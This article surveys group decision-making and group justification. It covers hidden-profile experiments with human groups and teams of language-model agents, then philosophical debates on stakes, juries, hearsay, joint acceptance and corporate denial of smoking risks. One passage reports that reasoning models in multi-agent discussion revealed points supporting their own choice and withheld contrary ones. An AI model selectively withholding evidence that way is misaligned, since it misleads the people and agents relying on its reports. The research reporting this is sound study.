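In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each participant saw four public facts and two private ones about each candidate, so a group had six private facts about the best candidate. Groups without help mentioned an average of only 1.7 of these, and all three members chose the best candidate in 32.6 per cent of groups.

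Other groups had help from a large language model. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against an emerging consensus, but it didn't have the facts about the candidates. Success rose to 56.5 per cent, whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. The model may have helped partly by getting people to agree, since success required a unanimous choice and the groups with help reached unanimity more often. Groups that it addressed as a whole mentioned more of the private facts, but still only 2.3 out of six.

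### Experiments on language models

Li and colleagues also built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for teams of AI agents, first released in 2025. Each agent in a team is a copy of the same language model with its own private facts. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, with ten runs per task. On average, agents chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents that had all the facts. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1 per cent in groups and about 98 per cent alone with all the facts.

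To find out what was going wrong, the researchers varied the discussion in three of the tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| What happened in the discussion | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| An extra agent summarised what the others had said | 10% |
| Ordinary discussion | 23% |
| The researchers told the agents that their facts might differ | 37% |
| The researchers told the agents to share all their information | 47% |
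| One of the four agents had instructions to dissent | 49% |
| Every agent had to disclose all its facts at the start | 97% |

So the agents could draw the right conclusion once the facts were shared, but they usually didn't share them. Summaries didn't help, presumably because a summary can't include what nobody has mentioned.

These figures probably exaggerate how badly AI teams do on ordinary problems. The researchers generated most of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and kept only those it nearly always failed when the facts were scattered and usually solved when it had all of them. They also told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences, which makes it harder to share everything. But the difference between ordinary discussion and forced disclosure is large enough to be convincing.

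Newer work shows that better-organised discussion can remove most of the problem. Babu and colleagues tested 12 models on HiddenBench, using a program that directs the agents' conversation without access to their private facts. If the agents start repeating themselves, for instance, the program prompts the one that has spoken least for a relevant fact that nobody has mentioned. Average accuracy was 26 per cent when agents simply took turns and 83 per cent with the best version of the program. Accuracy for one of the models, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, rose from 43 to 100 per cent.

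Training can help too. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), groups of agents trained on such tasks scored above 65 per cent, while an agent working alone stayed below 18 per cent. The group scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same tasks to choose between models during training.

Agents that reason better aren't necessarily more forthcoming. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a hiring task much like the heater example. Five agents compare two candidates by counting independent, equally important points in each one's favour. A typical agent can see four points for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger. If five such agents pool their points, the stronger candidate leads eleven to eight.

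In each round, an agent could reveal one of its private points. Models that reason before answering tended to reveal points that supported their own choice and withhold those that didn't. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, more often revealed enough evidence to settle the question. It used that evidence less well but still gained more from discussion.

Mansuri and colleagues also work out when discussion can rescue a group from a mistaken majority. Suppose that agents who privately disagree with the majority go along with it publicly at a rate c, and that those who go along come to agree privately at a rate a. Let γ be the net rate at which seeing disagreement moves agents towards the right answer. A small minority with the right answer will grow only if (1 − c)γ is greater than ca, which means that c must be below:

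> γ / (γ + a)

If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, for example, discussion can correct the majority only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55 per cent of the time. In the hiring task and on HiddenBench, groups gained less from discussion the further they were above their own threshold. But the model includes only the agents' answers, not the evidence they reveal, and it underestimates how often groups recover from a mistaken majority. The extra recoveries happened when agents revealed hidden evidence.

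A group can also get the right answer without putting its evidence together. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided medical and disaster reports among agents, then tested both their answers to a question and their reconstruction of all the facts. Even when all the information was reliable, dividing it reduced the accuracy of the reconstructions by about 34 per cent, but that of the answers by only 7 to 12 per cent. The researchers also planted false information in some reports, and the agents often answered correctly without detecting it, because the question didn't depend on it. When the researchers drew up broader treatment plans from the resulting flawed records, 43 per cent of them conflicted with plans based on the true facts.

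## Groups held to a stricter standard than their members

A group may need stronger grounds for a belief than its members do. It can then lack justification for something they justifiably believe, even if they have shared all their evidence and nobody has done anything wrong. This differs from the heater company case, where the people running the company never told each other about their test results.

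### What is at risk

Pragmatic encroachment is the view that how much evidence someone needs for a justified belief depends partly on what would happen if she were wrong. In an example of Biebel's, two people on a railway platform each hear from a stranger that the next train is the express. Sarah is going out to lunch on her day off. Nathan has an appointment at the immigration office and will have to leave the country if he is late. Both are 80 per cent confident that the stranger is right. Biebel thinks that this confidence is enough for Sarah to be justified in believing the stranger, but that Nathan needs to check.

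Biebel then describes two companies considering the same cable. Flatbed Incorporated would use it to tie 2,000-pound crates of fertiliser to lorries, and Skywashers Corporation would use it to hang window cleaners from skyscrapers. The seller tells both companies that internal tests showed the cable can withstand more than 5,000 pounds of force, but nobody else has verified this. Flatbed buys the cable and publishes the figure on its website. If the figure is a little too high, the cable will still hold the crates and Flatbed will only have to correct the website. Skywashers turns the cable down because a mistake could kill someone. Biebel concludes that Flatbed is justified in believing the figure but Skywashers would not be, even though both companies have the same evidence.

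This example compares two groups, but Biebel thinks a group's stakes can also differ from its members'. Suppose the jurors in a criminal trial all agree that the defendant is 65 per cent likely to be guilty. A juror who privately believes he is guilty might avoid him in future, which does little harm if she is wrong. If the jury believes it and acts on that belief, he will be punished. So Biebel thinks that each juror can be justified in believing that the defendant is guilty while the jury cannot, and that they should all vote to acquit.

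His other example comes from renting a flat. The letting company required a contract or an official letter as proof of income, but his new university had not yet produced either. He showed the company's agent, Jane, an email confirming the job and a spreadsheet with his salary. She believed him and started preparing the paperwork, but the company would not rent him the flat until the letter arrived. If he had been wrong about his income, Jane would have wasted only a little time, but the company might have had to evict him.

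### A threshold for acting

A simple calculation shows how the same confidence can be enough for Jane but not for the company. Suppose that acting on a claim brings a gain G if the claim is true and a loss L if it is false, both compared with holding back. If the probability of the claim is q, the expected benefit of acting is qG − (1 − q)L. This is positive when qG is greater than (1 − q)L, which means that q must be above:

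> L / (L + G)

Suppose Jane and everyone else at the company are 80 per cent confident that the applicant earns enough. Preparing the paperwork now saves Jane an hour later if he earns enough and wastes an hour if he doesn't. Letting the flat now instead of waiting for the letter gains the company £1,000 in rent if he earns enough and loses it £9,000 on an eviction if he doesn't.

| Action | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Threshold | Expected result at 80% |
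|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane prepares the paperwork | 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% | Saves 36 minutes |
| The company lets the flat | £1,000 | £9,000 | 90% | Loses £1,000 |

The confidence needed to act depends only on the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. At 80 per cent confidence, acting is worthwhile as long as the possible loss is less than four times the possible gain. A company with ten flats to let on the same terms would have ten times as much at stake but would need the same confidence. So a group doesn't need stronger evidence than its members just because it deals in larger sums.

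The formula gives a threshold for acting, which can't simply be the threshold for belief. Someone who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a gun is loaded should treat it as loaded, but she shouldn't believe that it is. Biebel connects belief to action through Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath's principle that a person is justified in believing something if and only if her grounds are good enough to justify any action based on it. On this principle, she isn't justified in believing that the gun is loaded, because a 1 per cent chance would not justify betting at even odds that it is.

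However, the principle causes trouble for the jury example, because voting to convict is one of the things a juror could do on the basis of her belief, and at 65 per cent she shouldn't do it. Biebel replies that people can set aside their own point of view and take up the group's when they act as members. On this view, a juror votes from the jury's point of view, and only what she does outside the jury room bears on her private belief. Her vote still seems to bear on her private belief, though, because Biebel also says that a believer's stakes include harm to other people, and the juror knows that her vote could help send an innocent man to prison.

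Jane's case avoids this problem because she can't let the flat on her own authority. But if she has no say in whether the company accepts an applicant's evidence, she isn't an operative member, so the principle about operative members doesn't apply to her. A manager who could approve the lease would be an operative member, but her decision could cost the company £9,000. In general, the people whose beliefs settle what a group does are also those whose mistakes do it serious harm. Biebel's argument therefore depends heavily on separating what someone believes privately from what she may rely on in her role.

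Even if that separation works, the amended principle covers only beliefs that the group holds. A jury that acquits does not believe that the defendant is guilty, so it is not a counterexample. A jury that convicted him on a 65 per cent probability of guilt would be one, because it would believe without justification what each juror justifiably believed on the same evidence.

One might object that a verdict doesn't express a belief, because the jurors are answering whether the evidence meets a legal standard. Biebel replies that the standard is part of how a jury makes up its mind. When jurors say they all think the defendant did it but can't convict, they are describing what they believe as individuals, not what the jury believes.

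### Stakes and evidence

Many philosophers deny that stakes affect justification. On their view, Sarah and Nathan are equally justified in believing that the train is the express, but Nathan would be reckless to rely on that belief. Simion agrees with Lackey that cases like Biebel's confuse practical with epistemic justification. Leary similarly argues that people in high-stakes cases ought to withhold belief only in a practical or all-things-considered sense. If so, Skywashers, which has as much evidence about the cable as Flatbed, would be no less justified in believing the figure, even though it shouldn't hang anyone from the cable.

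High stakes might affect whether someone has a belief rather than whether it would be justified. Ganson (2008), in *Evidentialism and Pragmatic Constraints on Outright Belief*, argues that believing something outright requires being confident enough to be willing to act on it in the circumstances. On this view, Nathan and Skywashers would not believe the claim, however good their evidence was.

Biebel's main reply is to repeat David Owens's challenge to say what determines how much evidence is enough, if the stakes don't. The formula above suggests a partial answer. Instead of money or time, G can stand for the value of having a true belief and L for the badness of having a false one, with suspending judgement worth nothing. *How inaccurate is your total doxastic state?* (2014) recounts Carl Hempel's observation that if G and L are equal, believing is the best option whenever the probability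 is above 50 per cent. If L is four times G, the threshold is 80 per cent. Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, likewise starts from the aim of having accurate beliefs and derives the requirement to believe whatever one is sufficiently confident of.

This account explains the threshold without mentioning lunch or immigration offices. But it doesn't specify how bad it is to be wrong compared with how good it is to be right, and the evidence about a train doesn't seem to settle that.

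### Cautious groups with bold members

Perhaps there is no single correct answer. Permissivism is the view that the same evidence can allow more than one rational attitude to a claim. *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment* (Quanbeck and Worsnip 2025) defends a version of it using two football fans, Liam and Noel. Their statistical model gives Manchester City a 90 per cent chance of beating Norwich City, and both are exactly 90 per cent confident of that result. Liam believes that Manchester City will win, but Noel, who cares more about avoiding mistakes, suspends judgement. Quanbeck and Worsnip think neither is making an error. In the formula, Liam might treat a false belief as four times as bad as a true one is good, which gives a threshold of 80 per cent, while Noel might treat it as 19 times as bad, which gives 95 per cent.

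A group might be like Noel while all its members are like Liam. Suppose some climate scientists spend years studying whether halving greenhouse gas emissions by 2030 would keep warming below 1.5°C. They review all the evidence together, and each concludes that it would. But their collaboration's policy is to accept such forecasts only when the evidence is exceptionally strong, and by that standard the group should suspend judgement. Each scientist sees this and says nothing in public, though some think the policy is too timid.

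This case is cleaner than the jury because nobody needs to have anything practical at stake and the scientists are clearly operative members. It is also fairly realistic. Particle physicists usually don't announce a discovery until the chance that background noise alone would produce such a strong signal is about one in 3.5 million, and many of them may be privately convinced well before that.

Those who reject permissivism will say that the evidence supports only one attitude, so either the scientists are too bold or the collaboration is too cautious. Another objection is that the scientists adopt the collaboration's standard whenever they work for it, so as members they suspend judgement too. But a scientist who belonged to two collaborations with different standards could then have to believe the forecast and suspend judgement about it at the same time. More plausibly, she has a single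 opinion and knows how to apply each collaboration's standard.

A more serious difficulty is that permissivism may allow too much. Quanbeck and Worsnip argue that Liam is permitted to suspend judgement and Noel to believe, because each of them could reasonably have had the other's attitude to risk. Neither may combine one attitude to risk with the belief that goes with the other. By the same reasoning, the collaboration could have adopted a bolder policy and justifiedly believed the forecast. Its evidence is good enough for belief, and it lacks justification only in the sense that it can't believe the forecast while keeping its present policy. The group would lack the scientists' justification in a stronger sense only if its own standard determined what it may believe. Some permissivists hold that each believer's standards are binding in this way.

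Quanbeck and Worsnip also use permissivism to offer an alternative to pragmatic encroachment. Some evidence is strong enough to permit belief but not to require it, so one may either believe or suspend judgement. Practical considerations can determine which of these one ought to do, all things considered, but they don't change what the evidence permits. So if the seller's tests provide evidence of this kind, Flatbed and Skywashers are both epistemically permitted to believe the figure, but Skywashers ought not to because of the danger. On this view, the two companies differ in what they ought to believe, all things considered, but not in epistemic justification.

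This helps with Lackey's worry about letting practical interests set the standard of evidence. The tobacco company Philip Morris stood to lose a lot of money if it accepted that smoking was dangerous, so it might claim to need extraordinary proof. Biebel replies that the stakes include its customers' lives, which matter far more than its profits. This reply is surely right, but it makes the case against the company depend on weighing lives against money, when the evidence alone seems to be enough. Quanbeck and Worsnip can say that once the evidence is strong enough to require belief, no financial interest can make it reasonable to suspend judgement.

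### Evidence that a jury may not use

A group might also have to ignore some of what its members know. In Schmitt's best-known example, which Lackey sets out in The Philosophers' Magazine, a jury is considering a murder charge. Every juror has learned that someone saw the defendant running from the scene with blood on his clothes. The report is reliable, but the judge rules that the jury may not consider it because it is hearsay, roughly a statement made outside the trial and used to show that what it says is true. The remaining evidence supports the defendant's innocence.

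Philosophers usually present this as a case where a group is justified and its members are not. The jury justifiedly believes that the defendant is innocent, but no juror is justified in believing this, because the hearsay is a defeater. If we ask about his guilt instead, it can also be a case where the members are justified and the group is not, since every juror has good reason to believe that he is guilty and the jury doesn't.

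The second reading needs stronger hearsay than the first. Suppose the admissible evidence leaves a 10 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty. A hearsay report that is nine times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent raises that chance to 50 per cent, and the jurors are not justified in believing either that he is guilty or that he is innocent. A report that is 81 times as likely if he is guilty raises the chance to 90 per cent, and they may well be justified in believing that he is guilty.

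Lackey replies that the ban on hearsay is legal, not epistemic. The law can require jurors to ignore the report when they reach a verdict, but that doesn't make the report worse evidence. The jury is therefore legally justified in acquitting, but both the jury and its members are epistemically justified in believing that the defendant is guilty. Most of the views of group evidence in the previous section support her. Every juror has the hearsay, so it counts as the jury's evidence on both the pooled view and the shared view. A joint acceptance account excludes it, because the jurors have not accepted it as the jury's reason.

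Simion answers that the ban is partly epistemic, because juries exist to assess evidence. In her view, the ban gives the jury, but not the individual jurors, a reason to disregard the report.

The official explanation of the rule gives some support to both sides. According to the committee notes in the United States Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence, Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), a witness may have misperceived, misremembered or misdescribed what happened. The courts therefore prefer witnesses to testify under oath, in person and subject to cross-examination, which helps to expose such mistakes. These are epistemic reasons for the rule. But the committee accepted that much evidence without these safeguards may be better than much evidence with them. It considered letting judges weigh each piece of hearsay on its merits and decided against it, partly because this would give judges too much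 discretion and make their rulings harder to predict. Those reasons concern the workability of the legal system and don't show that a particular report is unreliable.

So the rule may well make juries more accurate overall while making this jury less accurate. Since the report in the example is reliable by stipulation, Lackey seems to be right about what the jury's evidence supports. Simion's argument shows at most that a jury has a good reason to follow a rule that sometimes excludes good evidence.

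Biebel accepts Lackey's criticism of Schmitt's example but thinks his own jury example avoids it. His jurors and jury have exactly the same evidence, but the jury needs more evidence than a juror does to be justified. The law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt because a wrongful conviction is so bad, and Biebel argues that this is also a sound epistemic requirement, since beliefs that meet a higher standard are more likely to be true.

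This is correct, but it leaves out the true beliefs the juries would miss. Imagine 100 defendants, each 65 per cent likely to be guilty. Juries that believed all of them guilty would be right about 65 and wrong about 35. Juries that suspended judgement would avoid 35 false beliefs but miss 65 true ones. Someone who cared only about accuracy, and thought false beliefs as bad as true ones are good, would prefer the first result. The reason to prefer the second is that 35 innocent people would otherwise go to prison. That is an excellent reason to acquit, but Biebel and his opponents disagree about whether it is also a reason to think the juries would be unjustified in believing the defendants guilty.

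Schmitt's jury at least has an independent reason for ignoring the report. The judge excluded it under a general rule that applies whichever side the hearsay would help and whatever the jurors would like to find. If the jurors had agreed among themselves to ignore it because they liked the defendant, they would have no such excuse.

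## Evidence that a group refuses or invents

Jurors who ignored a reliable report because they liked the defendant would be tampering with their own evidence. Whether this could change what the jury is justified in believing depends on what makes something the jury's reason. On joint acceptance accounts of justification, something is the jury's reason because the jurors are willing to treat it as one.

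Schmitt's account, described in the first section, is the best known of these. The philosopher Raul Hakli offers another. As Schwengerer presents it, a group is justified in believing p if and only if it can answer reasonable challenges to p. Its answers must use reasons that the group accepts and that support p by the standards of its epistemic community, roughly the people who share its rules for judging evidence. The community also determines which challenges are reasonable and what counts as answering them.

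These accounts work well for groups whose members have odd private views. In *Group Knowledge and Epistemic Defeat*, Carter imagines three creationist experts who privately believe that the earth is less than 6,000 years old. They test a pot that a seller dates to about 300 AD, follow strict scientific standards, and conclude as a committee that it dates from about 14,000 BC. The committee's conclusion looks justified, and joint acceptance explains why, since the experts accepted the measurements as the committee's reason and set aside their religious beliefs. Hakli's own example is a group of weather forecasters who settle on a forecast that none of them believes.

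### Two ways to avoid the evidence

Lackey objects that if members can choose a group's reasons, they can choose them dishonestly. In her two thought experiments about Philip Morris, every operative member knows about the huge body of research on smoking, addiction, lung cancer and heart disease.

In Ignoring Evidence, each of them also believes that these dangers give the company a reason to think it should put warning labels on its cigarettes. But because so much is at stake financially and legally, none of them is willing to accept the dangers as the company's reason. In Fabricating Evidence, the same motives lead them to jointly accept that all scientists who study smoking and health are liars. They then accept this as the company's reason to think that the research is unreliable.

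Lackey's argument from Ignoring Evidence goes roughly as follows:

1. Something is the company's reason only if its operative members are willing to accept it jointly as one.
2. They can accept or refuse a reason at will, from any motive.
3. They refuse the research on the dangers of smoking, so it is not part of the company's evidence.
4. They accept a few other studies, which researchers carried out properly but on very few smokers, none of whom happened to get lung cancer.
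5. Those studies are now the company's only evidence, and they support the claim that smoking is safe.
6. So the company justifiedly believes that smoking is safe.

Lackey calls this conclusion absurd in The Philosophers' Magazine. She calls the general difficulty the Illegitimate Manipulation of Evidence Problem. If a group can become justified by entirely voluntary means, it can tamper with its evidence until it is justified in believing whatever suits it. Justification would then have little to do with truth. Joint acceptance accounts also imply that if Philip Morris did put labels on its cigarettes, it would be acting without a reason.

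A company can arrange the fourth step by selecting dishonestly from genuine studies. Suppose that one lifelong smoker in ten gets lung cancer, and that the company has 20 studies of ten smokers each. Each study has about a 35 per cent chance of including no cases, so about seven of them should include none. If the directors accept those seven and refuse the other 13, the company's evidence is 70 smokers with no lung cancer. Seventy smokers picked at random would have only about a one in 1,600 chance of this result, so the evidence looks excellent.

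Ignoring Evidence is a more serious problem for Schmitt than Fabricating Evidence. Schmitt requires a good reason, and a claim that nobody believes and nothing supports is hardly a good reason to dismiss decades of research. Graham and Lyons, in *The Structure of Defeat*, argue that an unjustified belief can't defeat a justified one. Someone who believes for no reason that a tank of piranhas is a hologram still shouldn't put her hand in it. Similarly, a company that decides for no reason that scientists are liars still shouldn't dismiss their findings. Lackey disagrees with Graham and Lyons about unjustified beliefs, but even if the company's claim did discredit the research, it would not be evidence that smoking is safe. In Ignoring Evidence, by contrast, the company need not rely on any bad reason. The small studies are real evidence, and the directors' fault is that they left out other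 evidence.

Hakli's account is less vulnerable than Schmitt's. If the company's epistemic community includes doctors, one of them can ask about the research, and the company will have no good answer. It could become justified at will only if it could also choose its community, perhaps by answering only to other tobacco companies.

### A ceiling on justification

Schwengerer replies to Lackey that joint acceptance gives a group only provisional justification, which normative defeaters can take away. He thinks Philip Morris is in the same position as Kornblith's physicist, who avoided anything that might count against his theory, when it refuses to accept research that everyone in charge of the company has read.

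He turns this into a general principle. If the evidence a group has differs from the evidence it should have, its belief is no more justified than its actual evidence makes it, or than it would be if the group had the right evidence and reasoned well from it. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a group's accepted evidence would justify a belief to degree 0.8, but the evidence it should have would justify it only to degree 0.6. The belief is then justified to degree 0.6. It is still justified to degree 0.6 if the two numbers are swapped, because evidence that the group has not accepted can lower its justification but never raise it.

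In Ignoring Evidence, the small studies might justify the claim that smoking is safe to degree 0.9. But Philip Morris should also have included all the other research, which lowers the ceiling on its justification to nearly zero. In Fabricating Evidence, the company's evidence includes a claim that should not be there, that the scientists are liars. Without that claim, the research counts fully again and the ceiling is just as low. Schwengerer draws on the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's work on what we can expect people to know. Goldberg discusses only missing evidence, and Schwengerer extends the idea to evidence that a group has but shouldn't.

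Whether a group is justified then depends on what evidence it should have. Schwengerer originally suggested imagining a single person with all the group's resources and asking what she should know, but he later decided that this was too vague. On his newer anchored joint acceptance account, a group should have a piece of evidence if it is relevant to the group's role in its community and easily available to the group. It is easily available if enough of the operative members have it or should have it, and their evidence is coherent.

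The idea of a role comes from Goldberg. We expect a doctor, but not a carpenter, to know the research on the side effects of an operation. Similarly, we expect a tobacco company to know what tobacco does to people.

How many members must have a piece of information for it to be easily available to the group depends on how much say each has in the subject. Suppose a company's finance officer has a weight of 0.75 on financial questions and the other five executives have 0.05 each. If the finance officer and one other executive know about a debt, their combined weight is 0.8, so the information is easily available to the company even though the other four executives don't have it. In the Philip Morris cases the total is 1, because every operative member knows about the research.

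Schwengerer requires a group to form its beliefs in a way that is reliable overall, even for provisional justification. Both Philip Morris cases could still meet this requirement, since a company might be right about leaf prices, taxes and delivery dates while basing what it accepts about cancer on money. But the requirement helps explain why a group should normally accept what its members know. A company whose official reasons had nothing to do with its members' knowledge would keep failing at whatever it tried to do. Refusing something that every director knows therefore takes a special effort, like the physicist's effort to avoid his colleagues.

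### Members who should have looked further

A normative defeater does not always make a group's justification differ from that of its members. In another of Schwengerer's cases, the executives of a tobacco company receive various newspapers every morning but open only the ones that never mention the dangers of smoking. They all believe that smoking is harmless, and so does the company. The same defeater leaves both the executives and the company unjustified.

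Silva's three detectives seem to be in a similar position. They stopped five minutes before they would have learned that the curator had moved the painting, and each knew that a little more work could easily turn up something important. Silva concludes that the team is not justified in believing that there was a theft. But every detective stopped too early, so it seems that none of them is justified either and that this is not a divergence case.

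In the doctor example, if she hasn't read the research, her own belief about the side effects is unjustified, while a carpenter with the same evidence may have done nothing wrong. If being a doctor can raise the standard for someone's own beliefs, being a detective presumably can too. This counts against the reply that the duty to keep looking comes with the job, and that each detective, as a private person, can perhaps reasonably believe there was a theft, as a visitor who saw the same evidence could.

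For each detective to be justified when the team is not, the team would have to neglect something that was no particular detective's responsibility. Suppose one detective checks the cameras, another checks the doors and the third interviews the guards, all thoroughly. Nobody phones the curator, because each reasonably assumes that one of the others is doing it. Perhaps each detective is then justified in believing that there was a theft, but the team is not.

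But it is hard to blame the team without blaming anyone in it. Carter relies on Lackey's principle that a group does something only if at least one member does something that contributes to it. If that is right, then presumably the team ought to have phoned the curator only if some detective ought to have done something about it. On Schwengerer's account, too, a team isn't expected to have evidence that none of its members has or should have. Ignoring Evidence is a more convincing divergence case, because the executives have read the research and have no gap in their own evidence.

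### How close this comes to Lackey's view

Lackey argues that joint acceptance theories face a dilemma. If joint acceptance determines a group's reasons, the group can manipulate its evidence. If something else determines them, the theory is no longer a joint acceptance account. Schwengerer answers that joint acceptance alone can still create justification, while the members' evidence can only limit it. He admits that this may look like a pyrrhic victory, because his test for available evidence comes largely from Lackey's account.

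The two views still differ about groups with unjustified members. Carter's pottery committee can be justified on Schwengerer's view but not on Lackey's, because none of the experts believes its conclusion. They also differ about what Philip Morris did wrong. Lackey thinks the company has a reason to put labels on its cigarettes and fails to act on it. Schwengerer thinks the company has no such reason but should have one, and that we can blame it for not having one.

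This second difference affects whether the members' justification reaches the company. On Lackey's view, the executives' justified beliefs can make the company justified in believing that smoking is dangerous, whatever they agree to say for it. On Schwengerer's view they can't, because the executives have accepted no reason for that belief on the company's behalf. (Whether the company is lying when it denies the danger is a further question, on which Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, also disagrees with Lackey.)

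Graham and Lyons distinguish between evidence that someone has but ignores and evidence that she lacks but should have. Philosophers call both "normative defeaters". In an example of the first kind, a woman dismisses her optometrist's warning about her eyesight. In an example of the second, someone should have looked under her doormat, where there is a letter that would change her mind. Graham and Lyons argue that we don't need to mention duties to explain what is wrong in the optometrist case, because the woman's total evidence doesn't support trusting her eyes.

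If what the executives know is part of the company's evidence, Philip Morris is like the woman with the optometrist, and no ceiling is needed. If only accepted evidence counts, it is like the person with the unread letter. That comparison seems strange, because the company's directors all know the evidence and have agreed not to accept it.

Relying on social roles also raises a problem. In *Resistance to Evidence*, Simion objects to using social expectations to explain what evidence people should have, because bad social norms could then affect what they are justified in believing. Schwengerer concedes that if Philip Morris alone determined what was relevant, the long-term effects of smoking would probably not count unless customers died fast enough to hurt sales. He relies on the wider community to make them count. But in a society that expected tobacco companies only to supply cigarettes,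 those effects would not count, and the company could be justified in believing that smoking is safe. Schwengerer could avoid this by counting any evidence the members have that bears on the belief, but his view would then be even closer to Lackey's.

Carter doubts that joint acceptance accounts can allow for normative defeaters. If the company ought to believe that smoking is dangerous, some member ought to help bring about that belief. This "ought" can't depend on anyone's plans or goals, since the requirement to respect evidence doesn't. But on a joint acceptance account, members commit to treating something as the company's view only on condition that the others do too. Carter concludes that the member's obligation would have to be both unconditional and conditional.

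This seems to confuse a duty to propose something with a commitment to abide by it. A director can have an unconditional duty to urge the board to accept the research, even if she is not committed to treating it as the company's view until the others agree.

The Philip Morris cases in Schwengerer and Lackey have a different problem. The amended principle covers only beliefs that the group and its members share, and in both cases the company's position contradicts what its members believe, so neither is a counterexample. But members can also invent evidence for something true. Suppose the directors of a tobacco company all know from the published research that smoking causes cancer. They want the company to say so because it is about to launch a substitute for cigarettes. But accepting the published research would help people who are suing the company, so they jointly accept a study that one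 of them has made up.

The company now believes that smoking causes cancer, and every director is justified in believing it, but the company's only reason is the fake study. If that study would justify the belief to degree 0.9, and the evidence the company should have would justify it to degree 0.99, Schwengerer's ceiling leaves the company's belief justified to degree 0.9. Lackey's account also makes the company justified, since the directors are justified and full disclosure of the evidence would only strengthen the case for the belief. Yet the company seems no better justified than Brown's detective, who had excellent evidence against Mr Big but believed he was guilty out of wishful thinking.

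Silva's requirement that a group properly base its belief on good evidence gives a better result. Schwengerer could get the same result by removing any evidence the group shouldn't have before working out its provisional justification. Either way, the case would be a counterexample to the amended principle. A summativist could reply that the company's belief is just the directors' beliefs, which rest on the real research, and that the fake study is only publicity.

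### Four kinds of tampering

A group's members can interfere with its evidence in at least four ways.

- **Ignoring:** the people who settle the group's view have the evidence but refuse to count it.
- **Withholding:** someone else has the evidence and keeps it from them.
- **Distorting:** someone passes the evidence on in a form that changes what it supports, or how strongly.
- **Fabricating:** someone supplies evidence that does not exist.

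To compare the effects of refusing and inventing evidence, suppose a tobacco company wants to know whether a new filter sheds harmful fibres, and starts with even odds. There are two independent studies. The large study's result is 200 times as likely if the filter is harmful, and the small study's result is ten times as likely if it is harmless. Together they make the odds 20 to 1 that the filter is harmful.

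A company chemist could hide the large study from the directors, or summarise it so badly that its result seems only twice as likely if the filter is harmful as if it is harmless. She could instead leave that study alone and invent a third, with a result that would be 400 times as likely if the filter were harmless. The directors could also ignore the large study or invent the third one themselves.

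| What happens | Chance of harm on the company's official evidence | Chance of harm on what the directors know |
|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 95% | 95% |
| The directors ignore the large study | 9% | 95% |
| The chemist withholds the large study | 9% | 9% |
| The chemist distorts the large study | 17% | 17% |
| The chemist fabricates a third study | 5% | 5% |
| The directors fabricate a third study | 5% | 95% |

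The company has the same official evidence whether the directors ignore the large study or the chemist hides it from them, but the directors' own evidence differs. If they ignore the study, they still have good reason to believe that the filter is harmful, whatever the company's position. If the chemist hides it, they may justifiedly believe that the filter is harmless. The company believes this too, and if the hidden study defeats its justification, the original principle about operative members is false. The case does not refute the weaker principle, which requires every member to be justified, because the chemist knows about the study and so is not justified in believing that the filter is harmless.

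Lackey and Schwengerer may disagree about whether the hidden study defeats the company's justification. On Lackey's account, the company is unjustified because full disclosure among the members would reveal the study. Schwengerer treats colleagues as easily available sources, so directors who never asked the chemist should have had the study. But if they asked and she lied, they may have done everything they should. The company's belief would then be justified, unless the chemist had enough weight on scientific questions for her own knowledge to count.

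That seems about right. We would probably regard the company as a victim if an outside laboratory deceived it, but if its own head of research did so, it would be strange to excuse the company on the grounds that nobody had told it.

The four kinds of tampering also differ in how easily someone could correct them. Directors who ignore a study need only change their minds, since they already know what it found. If a study is withheld, the directors may notice a gap, such as a test that the company paid for and never heard about again. A distorted summary fills that gap, so the directors have less reason to look for the original, but anyone who finds the original can compare the two. A fabricated study has no original, and the directors may discover the fraud only if they ask for the data and nobody can produce it.

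## When a company's official position contradicts what its executives believe

The directors of a company can deny a danger by agreeing on what the company will say, without hiding or inventing any evidence. Lackey's *Group belief* (Oxford University Press) gives an example loosely based on a real case. As in Ignoring Evidence, the directors of Philip Morris all know the dangers of smoking, but for financial reasons they openly agree on an official company position that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful. The company prints this in its advertisements and defends it against objections.

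Lackey thinks that the company is plainly lying. On Lackey's definition, a group lies when it states something, believes that it is false, and intends to be deceptive about it. The argument against joint acceptance then goes as follows:

1. Philip Morris lies when it says that smoking is safe.
2. A group lies only if it believes that what it says is false.
3. So Philip Morris believes that smoking is not safe.
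4. If joint acceptance settled what a group believes, Philip Morris would believe that smoking is safe, and would not believe the opposite.
5. So joint acceptance does not settle what a group believes.

Schwengerer's ceiling on justification does not answer this argument. It can make the company's belief unjustified, but a company that sincerely states an unjustified belief is not lying.

### Three answers

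There are three main views of what Philip Morris believes.

| What the company believes | Is it lying? | How it compares with its directors |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking is harmful | Yes | It shares their belief and their justification |
| Smoking is safe | No | It has an unjustified belief that contradicts their justified one |
| Neither; it only has a policy of saying that smoking is safe | Only if a group can lie without believing the opposite of what it says | It lacks their belief, so it has no belief to be justified or unjustified |

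Lackey's own account supports the first answer and also implies that the company's belief is justified. So if Lackey is right, the standard example of a company that lacks its executives' justification is not a real example. On either of the other answers, the company is an exception to the original principle about operative members but, like the earlier Philip Morris cases, not to the amended one.

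The main argument for the second answer is that we credit groups with beliefs in cases that look very similar. In another of Lackey's examples, a philosophy department can admit one more graduate student. Its members agree that Jane Smith is the most qualified applicant, although each privately thinks only that the administration is most likely to approve her. The department tells the administrators that she is the best, argues for her and works hard to recruit her. Many philosophers would say that the department believes she is the best. Philip Morris treats the claim that smoking is safe in the same way as the department treats its claim about Smith.

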